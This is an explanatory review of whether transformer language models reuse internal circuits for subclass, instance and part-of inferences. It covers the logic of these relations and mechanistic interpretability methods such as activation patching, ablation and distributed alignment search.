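# Do transformers have reusable circuits for is-a and member-of inference?

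## What are is-a and member-of inferences, and what would a shared circuit for them be?

Is-a and member-of inferences are conclusions based on which things belong to which classes, and which classes lie inside wider ones. "A sparrow is a bird" puts the class of sparrows inside the class of birds, so if birds have feathers, sparrows do too. "Socrates is a human" puts one individual in a class. Together with "all humans are mortal", it implies that Socrates is mortal. Logicians call a two-premise argument of this sort a syllogism.

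Language models can make both kinds of inference. Most are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, researchers can observe and alter its computation as it runs. They want to know whether the same internal parts handle these inferences for sparrows, Socrates and chemical compounds, or whether each case uses different parts. Most of the experiments used such open models with up to about 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for larger commercial systems.

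### Relations that English runs together

Subclass-of holds between a class and a wider class that contains it, as in "sparrows are birds". The textbook section *Classes and Properties* defines S as a subclass of C if every individual of type S is also of type C, or S ⊆ C in set notation. Linguists call the word for the wider class a hypernym, so "bird" is a hypernym of "sparrow". Instance-of, also called member-of here, holds between an individual and a class, as in "Socrates is a human", or x ∈ C.

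The label "is-a" has long been used for both relations and for others. In *What is-a is and isn't*, Brachman (1983) catalogued the meanings it had been given by designers of semantic networks, early AI systems that stored knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. He recommended breaking "is-a" into its components and building on those instead.

The two relations obey different rules:

- If A is a subclass of B, and B is a subclass of C, then A is a subclass of C. Sparrows are birds and birds are animals, so sparrows are animals. In a word, subclass-of is transitive.
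- If x is an instance of A, and A is a subclass of B, then x is an instance of B. Socrates is a human and humans are mammals, so Socrates is a mammal.
- If x is an instance of A, and A is an instance of B, nothing follows about x and B. Socrates is a human and human is a species, but Socrates is not a species.

Russell (1903), in *The Principles of Mathematics*, also used Socrates to make the last point: Socrates is a man, and men are a class, but Socrates is not a class. Russell credited the mathematician Giuseppe Peano with insisting on the distinction and complained that earlier logic, except Gottlob Frege's, had confused the two relations. *Help:Basic membership properties*, a guide for editors of the free online database Wikidata, gives a more current example. Angela Merkel is an instance of politician, and politician is an instance of profession, but Merkel is not a profession.

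Class order explains the failure. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) defines individuals as having order zero, a first-order class as having no classes among its instances, and a second-order class as having only first-order classes as instances. An instance-of step goes up one order, while a subclass-of step stays at the same order. Socrates is an instance of human, a first-order class, and human is an instance of species, a second-order class. Socrates is not an instance of species, because he is an individual and all instances of species are first-order classes. A few very general classes, such as entity, have instances of different orders. Socrates and the class of humans are both entities, but Socrates being an entity does not follow from the class of humans being one.

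"All humans are mortal" gives humans a property, whereas "humans are mammals" puts them in a class. Logically the difference is slight, since we can treat mortal things as a class and apply the same rule. Property inheritance means concluding that a member or subclass has a property because its class has it. In the textbook's example, a knowledge base can describe the common attributes of mammals once instead of repeating them for every individual, which saves a great deal of storage. But some properties belong to the class as a whole and are not inherited. Miller and Hristea, who worked on the dictionary-like database WordNet, give the example "Women are numerous". Concluding from this that Rosa Parks is numerous would be the same mistake as calling Socrates a species.

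Membership of a class is easily confused with membership of a collection, such as a tree in a forest, a juror on a jury or a ship in a fleet. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) distinguishes the two. Things belong to a class because they resemble its other members, but to a collection because they are near its other members or socially connected to them. For example, Wikidata's editors list the Brazil national football team as an instance of a class of teams. The team's goalkeeper is a member of the team but not an instance of it.

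Part-of is the relation between a handle and its cup. It is transitive as long as its sense stays fixed. Simpson's finger is part of Simpson's hand, and the hand is part of Simpson's body, so the finger is part of the body. Winston and colleagues also give an example in which the sense changes. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), some philosophers take such cases to prove that belonging to a group is not parthood at all, while others reply that the arm is part of the group, but not a *direct* part. On either account, inferences based only on the words "part of" will sometimes be wrong.

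Part-of also combines with subclass-of, but the result is a part-of relation, not a subclass-of one. Wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, so wings are parts of creatures, but wings are not creatures. The relations are not always easy to tell apart. Winston and colleagues concede that a chair is both a kind of furniture and an item of furniture. Their example of transitive class inclusion goes from Hamburg to cities to human settlements, but Hamburg is an individual, so the first step is instance-of and the second is subclass-of.

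### How WordNet and Wikidata record the difference

WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by meaning. Its first versions used the same "is a" link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman". In *WordNet Nouns* (2006), Miller and Hristea describe how they separated the two by hand. They went through 24,073 candidate sets and tagged 7,671 as instances. The link from peach to drupe (a stone fruit) is still marked with the old symbol, "@", while the link from Berlin to city is marked with a new one, "@i".

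Some words were hard to classify as instances or classes. Beethoven the composer is an instance, but in "she loved to listen to Beethoven" the name refers to a class of compositions. The two taggers disagreed about the Bible. One saw it as a single sacred text and the other as a class that includes the King James and other versions, and they settled on the class. The file-format documentation for version 3.0, WordNet's *WNINPUT* (2006), lists separate symbols for the hypernym, for the instance hypernym, and for the whole to which a thing belongs as a member, as a substance or as a part. But the glossary, WordNet's *WNGLOSS* (2006), still describes an instance as "a specific form of hyponym", where a hyponym is a term for a narrower kind.

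Wikidata also has separate properties for instance-of (P31), subclass-of (P279) and part-of (P361). It doesn't formally define them or work out their consequences, so users have to build the logic into their queries. To list every instance of a class, Patel-Schneider and Doğan query for items that reach it by exactly one P31 link followed by any number of P279 links. The same rule gives the inference that Socrates is a mammal because he is a human and humans are mammals.

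Human editors find the distinction hard to apply. Wikidata's *subclass of (P279)* page warns them not to confuse the property with instance-of, but *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) found that editors had removed about 935,000 subclass-of statements and replaced 444,000 of them with instance-of statements. About 44,000 changes went the other way. In June 2024 the class human did not qualify as first-order, partly because several humans were recorded as instances of themselves. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, drew repeated samples of 100 entities from each of six subject areas. They found structural errors in at least 40% of the entities in most areas, and in 80% to nearly 100% in fields such as genetics and geography. Their test was strict, however, because it counted a class as an error if it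 was also an instance of another substantive class, which Wikidata's own guidance allows.

Researchers need lists of true is-a and member-of facts to test language models. If they take the labels from an uncleaned source and find that one mechanism serves both relations, they cannot tell whether the model merges the relations or the result comes from labels that mix them up.

### The parts of a transformer

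A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at position i in layer l as

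h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l),

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The formula leaves out some housekeeping, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps. What matters is the plus signs. Each part adds to the stream and overwrites nothing, so researchers can ask what any single part contributed. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory that the layers read from and write to.

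An attention head moves information between positions in two parts. The query-key half determines where the information comes from. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by a constant, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. The output-value half determines what information the head moves. It computes a value vector at each of the same positions, takes the weighted sum of these vectors, and writes a transformed version of the sum into the current position's stream. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but move different information from it.

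An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Individual neurons in an MLP often respond to unrelated things, because the model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore often look for a subspace instead. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible vectors, and each direction may involve many neurons. The vector for "sparrow" could hold "bird" information along a few directions and information about spelling and grammar along others.

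A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. When a passage opens with "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", the model has to predict "urs", the token that followed "D" the first time. At "urs", one head writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "D". At the later "D", a second head uses that information to attend to "urs" and raise its score. To test whether such parts produce the behaviour, researchers replace their activity with activity from another run (activation patching) or remove it (ablation) and see whether the answer changes.

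The definition doesn't specify how large a circuit's units should be. Rai and colleagues note that some studies use whole heads and MLPs as units, while others use much smaller features. This choice affects any claim about sharing, because two tasks could depend on the same layers but different heads within them, or on the same head but different directions in its output.

### Recalling a category and deriving one

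Suppose a model completes "A sparrow is a" with "bird". The prompt doesn't say that sparrows are birds, so the model must be recalling a fact stored in its weights during training. Now suppose the prompt is "Every blicket is a dax. Fen is a blicket. Therefore Fen is a" and the model answers "dax". The words are invented, so the model can't have learned this fact in training and has to infer it by combining the two premises in the prompt.

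The Socrates example is a poor test of whether a model is reasoning from the prompt or recalling from memory. "Socrates is mortal" occurs so often in logic textbooks and elsewhere that a model could produce it from memory and ignore the premises. Tests can rule this out by using invented words or false premises. If the prompt says that all humans are immortal, a model that reasons from the prompt should conclude that Socrates is immortal, while one that relies on memory will answer "mortal". Some tasks require both the prompt and memory. For example, if a prompt gives birds an invented property and asks whether sparrows have it, the model must get the property from the prompt and recall that sparrows are birds.

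In "A sparrow is a", the model makes its prediction at the last token, but "sparrow" appears earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions, so even plain recall needs them. A head that carries forward whatever information is at the subject's position would be active in both recall and inference. Finding that head in both would show that they share a way of moving information, but not that the model works out the category in the same way each time.

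### What "reusable" could mean

The weakest kind of reuse is across concepts within one relation. The parts of the model that take sparrow to bird would also take salmon to fish and hammer to tool. Alternatively, the model could store a separate association for each word. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can identify the parts using one group of concepts, then intervene on them while the model answers questions about other concepts. If the intervention changes those answers in the predicted way, the parts are general. Researchers also need to test prompts unrelated to categories, because some parts may only help the model produce any noun after "is a".

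Reuse across relations is the stronger claim that the same parts serve subclass-of and instance-of, and perhaps part-of as well. It would be supported if disabling parts identified on one relation impaired the others but left unrelated tasks mostly intact. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports shared parts in the circuits for two other tasks, working out which person in a sentence receives something and naming the colour of a listed object. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for one task also belonged to the circuit for the other. Neither task involves categories, so this shows only that such sharing is possible. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming that circuits will or won't be reused in a new setting.

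Invalid chains provide an extra test of this claim. A mechanism that only followed links, from X to Y and from Y to Z, would get the sparrow, Socrates and Simpson's finger right, but it would also conclude that Socrates is a species and that Simpson's arm belongs to the Philosophy Department. A model that accepts the valid chains and rejects the invalid ones must have some information about which relation each premise expresses, either inside the shared parts or in something that controls them. Experiments that use only valid chains cannot distinguish such a model from one that only follows links.

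A circuit might also serve one relation across different wordings and forms of inference. "Sparrows are birds", "every sparrow is a kind of bird" and "Is a sparrow a bird?" express or ask about the same fact, and a conclusion can take one step or several. The evidence for such a circuit would be that parts identified with one wording or form keep their causal effect with another. Sharing may well be a matter of degree. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes an earlier test by Nainani and colleagues, in which a known circuit reappeared under reworded prompts with additional input connections. The paper also notes a weakness in its own comparison of symbolic and natural-language prompts. Both called for a yes or no, so the parts they shared might have been processing the evidence or only preparing that kind of answer. Changing the answer format along with the wording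 would help to separate the two.

Finally, different subject areas might use separate subspaces that are organised alike. Animals could have one set of directions for their categories and tools another, with classes and subclasses arranged in the same pattern in each. Swapping activity within the animal subspace would then change answers about animals but not about tools. Yet a simple mapping between the two subspaces, fitted on some concepts, would correctly place concepts left out of the fitting. This would be reuse only in a loose sense, because the two subspaces would share an arrangement but neither would handle both subjects. Both subjects could still use many of the same larger components, since a single attention head can carry information about animals in one set of directions and about tools in another.

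## How do researchers find the parts of a model that carry a relation, and test them?

The claim that a model reuses a circuit is causal, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test it. Observing which heads and MLPs are active isn't enough, because nearly all of them are active on every prompt. Researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, use these to locate the parts that matter, and then test those parts.

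### Pairs of prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a task for circuit research as a set of paired clean and corrupted prompts plus a measure of the model's answer. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical but call for different answers. In one of the paper's examples, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The model processes what the two prompts share in much the same way, so comparing the two runs reveals only the parts that respond to the difference.

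For is-a and member-of inferences, researchers can change four things:

| Change | Clean prompt (answer) | Corrupted prompt (answer) | What the pair isolates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A sparrow is a kind of (bird) | A salmon is a kind of (fish) | Parts that carry the subject or its category |
| Category | Every blicket is a dax. Fen is a blicket. Therefore Fen is a (dax) | Every blicket is a wug. Fen is a blicket. Therefore Fen is a (wug) | Parts that carry the class name from the premise to the answer |
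| Linking term | Every blicket is a dax. Every mib is a wug. Fen is a blicket. Therefore Fen is a (dax) | Every blicket is a dax. Every mib is a wug. Fen is a mib. Therefore Fen is a (wug) | Parts that match the term shared by two premises |
| Relation word | The category of a banana is (fruit) | The colour of a banana is (yellow) | Parts that select which fact about bananas to give |

Swapping the subject can't reveal which parts of the model detect that a question is about categories, because both prompts are about categories. To find those parts, researchers have to change the relation word. The new word should have the same number of tokens as the original so that positions in the two runs line up.

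The best evidence of how much this choice matters comes from indirect object identification, the task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The circuit has become the most common benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Some of its heads detect that a name occurs twice.

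*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of corrupting these prompts. One of the heads involved in detecting the repeated name ranked second in importance out of 144 when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when the names were only swapped. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the parts of the model that register repetition behave much the same in the original and corrupted runs.

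### Activation patching

With a pair of prompts in hand, activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, "A sparrow is a kind of", and store the output of every part.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, "A salmon is a kind of", and record the logit difference, here the score for "bird" minus the score for "fish".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one part with its stored clean value. Let everything after it recompute, and record the new logit difference.

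Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The normalised score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5.

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, 0.5 means it closed half the gap between the two answers, and 1 means complete restoration. Scores can also be negative or exceed 1. Scores for different parts don't have to add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the part is responsible for half the effect.

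Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted value into the clean run. Suppose this lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2.5, a drop of 0.5, whereas restoring the part raised it by 2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show that the effect of corrupting a part equals the effect of restoring it plus an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the model. Here the term is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A negative value suggests that other parts supply much of the same information in the clean run.

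The two directions of patching can give very different results. L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small), which helps write the correct name into the answer, scored 2.575 when the researchers restored it and only 0.294 when they corrupted it. Across all heads, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 with swapped names, 0.509 with unrelated names, and as low as 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. A list of a model's most important heads for a relation therefore means little without the direction of patching and the corrupted prompts used.

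Path patching changes one part's effect on another along a chosen route, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later part receives. To test whether head A matters because of its effect on head B, researchers compute what B would output if A had its corrupted value and everything else upstream of B stayed clean. They insert that output at B and let the rest of the model recompute. In the linking-term prompts above, A might mark "dax" as the class that goes with "blicket", and B might use the mark to find the answer. If corrupting this route changes the answer from "dax" to "wug", the route belongs in the circuit.

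A patching score measures one part's effect while the parts before it keep their usual values, and it may not hold when those values change. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) proved that on simplified connections, patching one place at a time can miss some interactions entirely. They propose patching both places together. When they did this with two connected heads in the indirect-object circuit, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the single-head measurements held for that connection.

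### Faster ways to search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between parts, and exact patching needs a separate run for each of them on each prompt. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects from a gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as an internal value changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the idea to connections. For the connection from part u to part v, the estimated effect is

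(z′ − z) · ∇L,

where z and z′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss (for example, the logit difference with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for every connection.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the clean and corrupted values. It fails when the rate is zero at the clean value but not closer to the corrupted value. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as a value x rises from 0 to 1, then stays constant as x rises further. If x is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, corruption raises the loss by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

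Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.2, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6. That is still too low, but the connection no longer looks irrelevant. The real method blends the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and the researchers found that five steps were enough.

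They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming hypernyms. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 connections, whereas EAP-IG's were much better. But when the researchers scored connections by logit difference on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while a circuit from exact patching quickly passed 80%. Gradient scores are good for narrowing the search, but researchers still have to confirm the result with exact interventions.

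*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses learned head masks, which give each attention head a trainable number that controls how likely it is to be selected. A program repeatedly draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole, and adjusts the numbers to favour the sets that do the most damage when patched. The sets start large and shrink. Patching heads together can reveal joint effects that single-head patching misses.

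On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching of every head took 97 minutes. On two smaller models, training was slower than exact patching. The researchers also measured how much damage removing small circuits caused, across five tasks in three models. With one setting per model, their method averaged 0.65, exact patching 0.64 and the better version of EAP-IG 0.51. The method's advantage over exact patching is therefore mainly speed on large models.

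### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use smaller units than heads and MLPs. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that represents their activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of birds. The researchers then hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. The graph for "A sparrow is a" might contain a path from a sparrow feature to a bird feature to the output "bird".

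A graph of this kind covers one prompt and describes the substitute model, which only approximates the original. It also doesn't show why a head attended where it did, because the attention patterns are held fixed. Before treating a path as part of the original model's computation, researchers need to change the features' activity in that model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

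Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Using a single run of the original model, their method finds, for each head in the circuit, which earlier parts wrote the information that made the head attend to a particular token. They traced how Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An MLP in layer 17 adds information at "is" that leads a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas", and the head then moves "Austin" to the final position. The method does not trace what caused an MLP to write its output, which could matter a good deal for category facts if MLPs retrieve them.

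### Necessity and sufficiency

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ablate it, and separately ablate everything else. Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the part's average over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what is specific to one. In many recent studies, researchers instead insert the part's output from a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues, citing Lawrence Chan and colleagues, warn that zero may lie far outside a part's normal range, so zero ablation can break the model even when the part is unimportant.

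Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues turn the two tests into scores:

- Necessity = (intact − circuit ablated) / (intact − all ablated)
- Sufficiency = (rest ablated − all ablated) / (intact − all ablated)

They call the necessity score "kill" and the sufficiency score "faithfulness", the usual term in the field. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the intact model and −1 with everything ablated. If ablating the circuit leaves 1, its necessity is 2/4 = 0.5. If ablating everything else leaves 2.6, its sufficiency is 3.6/4 = 0.9. This circuit can do the task almost alone, but the model keeps half its performance without it, which could mean that other parts can replace it.

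"Everything" here means every unit of the kind under study, which in these experiments was the attention head. The MLPs kept working throughout, so a set of heads that is sufficient in this sense might still depend on the MLPs for the fact that sparrows are birds.

The scores don't always stay between 0 and 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

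Neither score shows that a circuit is specific to one relation, since ablating parts that every task needs would also ruin the answers.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what information a part of the model carries, whereas ablation can show only that the part matters. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model works out a subject's class and uses it to answer questions about the subject's properties. Researchers run a base prompt, "A sparrow's body is covered in", and a source prompt, "A salmon's body is covered in". They copy the activation that supposedly holds the class from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from "feathers" to "scales".

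This version of the test is too easy to pass because copying the whole vector for "salmon" would produce "scales" even if the model stored that fact about salmon directly, without using the class of fish. A stricter test copies only the class information. The model should then attribute other properties of fish, such as gills, to the sparrow, but its answers about how to spell "sparrow" should not change.

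Researchers rarely know in advance where the class information lies within a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a subspace for it. If z is the base vector and z′ the source vector, the intervention replaces z with

z + WᵀW(z′ − z),

where the rows of W are directions of length one at right angles to each other. W measures how far the two vectors differ along those directions, and Wᵀ turns the answer back into a vector.

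Take W = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 2) and z′ = (3, −1):

1. The difference z′ − z is (2, −3).
2. Along W, the difference is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.2.
3. Multiplying W by −1.2 gives the vector (−0.72, −0.96).
4. Adding this to the base gives (0.28, 1.04).

The swap changed only the information along W. The base vector's coordinate along W went from 2.2 to 1.0, the same as the source's. Its coordinate in the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stayed at 0.4, although the source's is −3.

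To learn W, researchers perform the swap on many pairs of prompts and adjust W until the model gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then try new pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of answers that match the prediction. To test transfer, they apply the same W to other concepts, subject areas or relations.

Because DAS looks for any directions that produce the desired answers, it may find some that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have argued that swapping a subspace can work by activating a dormant pathway. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that other researchers dispute this. One precaution is to also run DAS on an arbitrary control task, to see how well it does when there is no real structure to find.

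Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also object that interchange intervention accuracy compares final answers and doesn't directly check that the intermediate steps match the hypothesis. They propose translating the model's activations into the hypothesis's terms after each step and comparing the result with what the hypothesis predicts. They also test the steps in sequence, since small errors can accumulate. If five steps are each wrong in 5% of cases, the whole account could be wrong in up to 25%. They applied these checks to small models trained on arithmetic and logic puzzles, where the steps are much easier to state than in a language model.

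### Decoding a relation is not evidence of use

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They might train one to tell from the vector at "sparrow" whether the word names a bird or a fish. If the probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain information about the category. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, this doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information to produce an answer.

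For example, suppose a vector has two coordinates, both 1 for birds and −1 for fish, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate will classify every word correctly, even though changing that coordinate will never change the model's answer.

Ahmad and colleagues found something similar in four open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false. The researchers used only the weights to list neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", then intervened on each one. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no effect and some pushed against the correct verdict, although their connection with truth words was just as easy to read from the weights.

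If an experiment tests every relation in true-or-false form, verdict neurons like these may be shared across relations only because the answer format is the same.

### When other parts compensate

Ablating a part may have little effect because other parts make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the indirect-object circuit, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name into the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight "backup" heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the individual effects.

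The same thing could mislead researchers studying relations. Suppose they use subclass-of prompts to find some heads, ablate them, and see no change on instance-of prompts. The model may use different heads for the two relations, or backup heads may have taken over.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure every other head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them ablated, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Their method scored 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of about 0.40, so the method's success depended on ablating the main heads in particular.

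Another remedy is to hold later parts at their clean values so that they can't compensate. When Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues did this, the effect of corrupting the name movers rose from 0.14 to 1.16, while the backups' effect fell from 0.74 to 0.60. But using the technique throughout the search for circuits made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama, so it seems safer as a check on a known circuit than as a default.

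Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating parts are active all along. In their true/false experiments, many directions pushed against the verdict in the intact model, and pushed less as the researchers weakened the main signal. On this account, the apparent repair would be a reduction in that opposition.

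Measurements by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues suggest that the label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. One backup head harms the answer when the name movers are present (−0.36) but helps it when they are removed (0.24). Another has little effect when they are present (0.05) and helps when they are removed (0.31). Three more have about the same effect in both conditions. Because some heads help more when others are removed, ablating one part at a time can badly underestimate its importance.

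### When circuits differ from prompt to prompt

Most methods average their scores over a dataset and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on which of the two people came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by the prompt's wording instead.

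Attention head L9H9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received different information in each. Earlier heads marked the name as the second item in a pair when the recipient came second, and supplied more general cues about sentence structure when the recipient came first. In a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also shared components but often used signals specific to the language. The descriptions of these signals are tentative because another language model wrote them, but the finding that the signals differ doesn't depend on the descriptions. Two relations could likewise use the same heads with different signals.

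Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. On Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 for faithfulness on the box task, and one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture combined connections from both tasks, and scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit found on a mixture of subclass-of and instance-of prompts could therefore work well for both relations even if the model has a separate mechanism for each.

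The safer design is to find a circuit for each relation separately and run each circuit on the other relation's prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao did this with variants of the same task. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Comparing the circuits' connections was a poor substitute for this test. The median overlap (the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. When researchers don't know which prompts belong together, they can first group them by which connections score highly on each, then search for a circuit within each group. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also recommends searching separately for each prompt template.

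### When the result depends on the ablation or the data

Ahmad and colleagues compare an ablation to a dose. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the signal that distinguishes them. On their scale, 4 is a dose of +1, 3 is 0, and 2 is −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3, which goes far past removal and pushes the model strongly towards "false". If the neuron's average over the dataset is 3.5, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5 and removes only half the signal. Two studies could therefore ablate the same neuron and disagree about its importance. Inserting several values and plotting the response avoids relying on a single arbitrary dose.

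Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show how much such choices can change a whole circuit. They searched for a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task where the model is given the year a war started and must name a later year for its end. Switching from averages to corrupted values, and from the sum of the scores to their median, produced a circuit whose overlap with the original one was only 0.086. The two circuits' outputs differed from the full model's in 20% and 19% of cases, so performance gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

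The choice of examples also affects which circuit a search finds. When the researchers repeated the EAP-IG search on resampled prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. A newer method called CEAP does at least as well as EAP-IG on this measure, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Overlap between the circuits for two relations should be compared with the overlap between repeated searches for the same relation. An overlap of 0.56 between the circuits for subclass-of and instance-of would not by itself show that the mechanisms are separate, because repeated searches for the same circuit overlapped by about that much on average.

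## How does a model recall the category of something it already knows?

To complete "A sparrow is a kind of", a model has to combine two pieces of information: the subject is a sparrow, and the answer should be its category. The first becomes available at "sparrow" and the second over the words "is a kind of". The model predicts the next word at the last token, "of". Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked out a general account of how transformers do this for facts such as which country a landmark is in. Only a few of their experiments tested categories.

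### What the early layers add at the subject

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to show that MLPs add facts about a subject to the residual stream at its last token, well before the final layers. Researchers call this enrichment. The vector at "sparrow" starts out representing little more than the word itself, but several layers later it might also contain information about birds, feathers and small size.

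Attention heads can't use later tokens, so the model enriches "sparrow" in the same way in "A sparrow is a kind of" and "A sparrow is covered in". In prompts of this form, enrichment therefore can't be specific to is-a. It could be if the relation came first, as in "The category of a sparrow is", because heads could then carry information about the relation to the subject's position.

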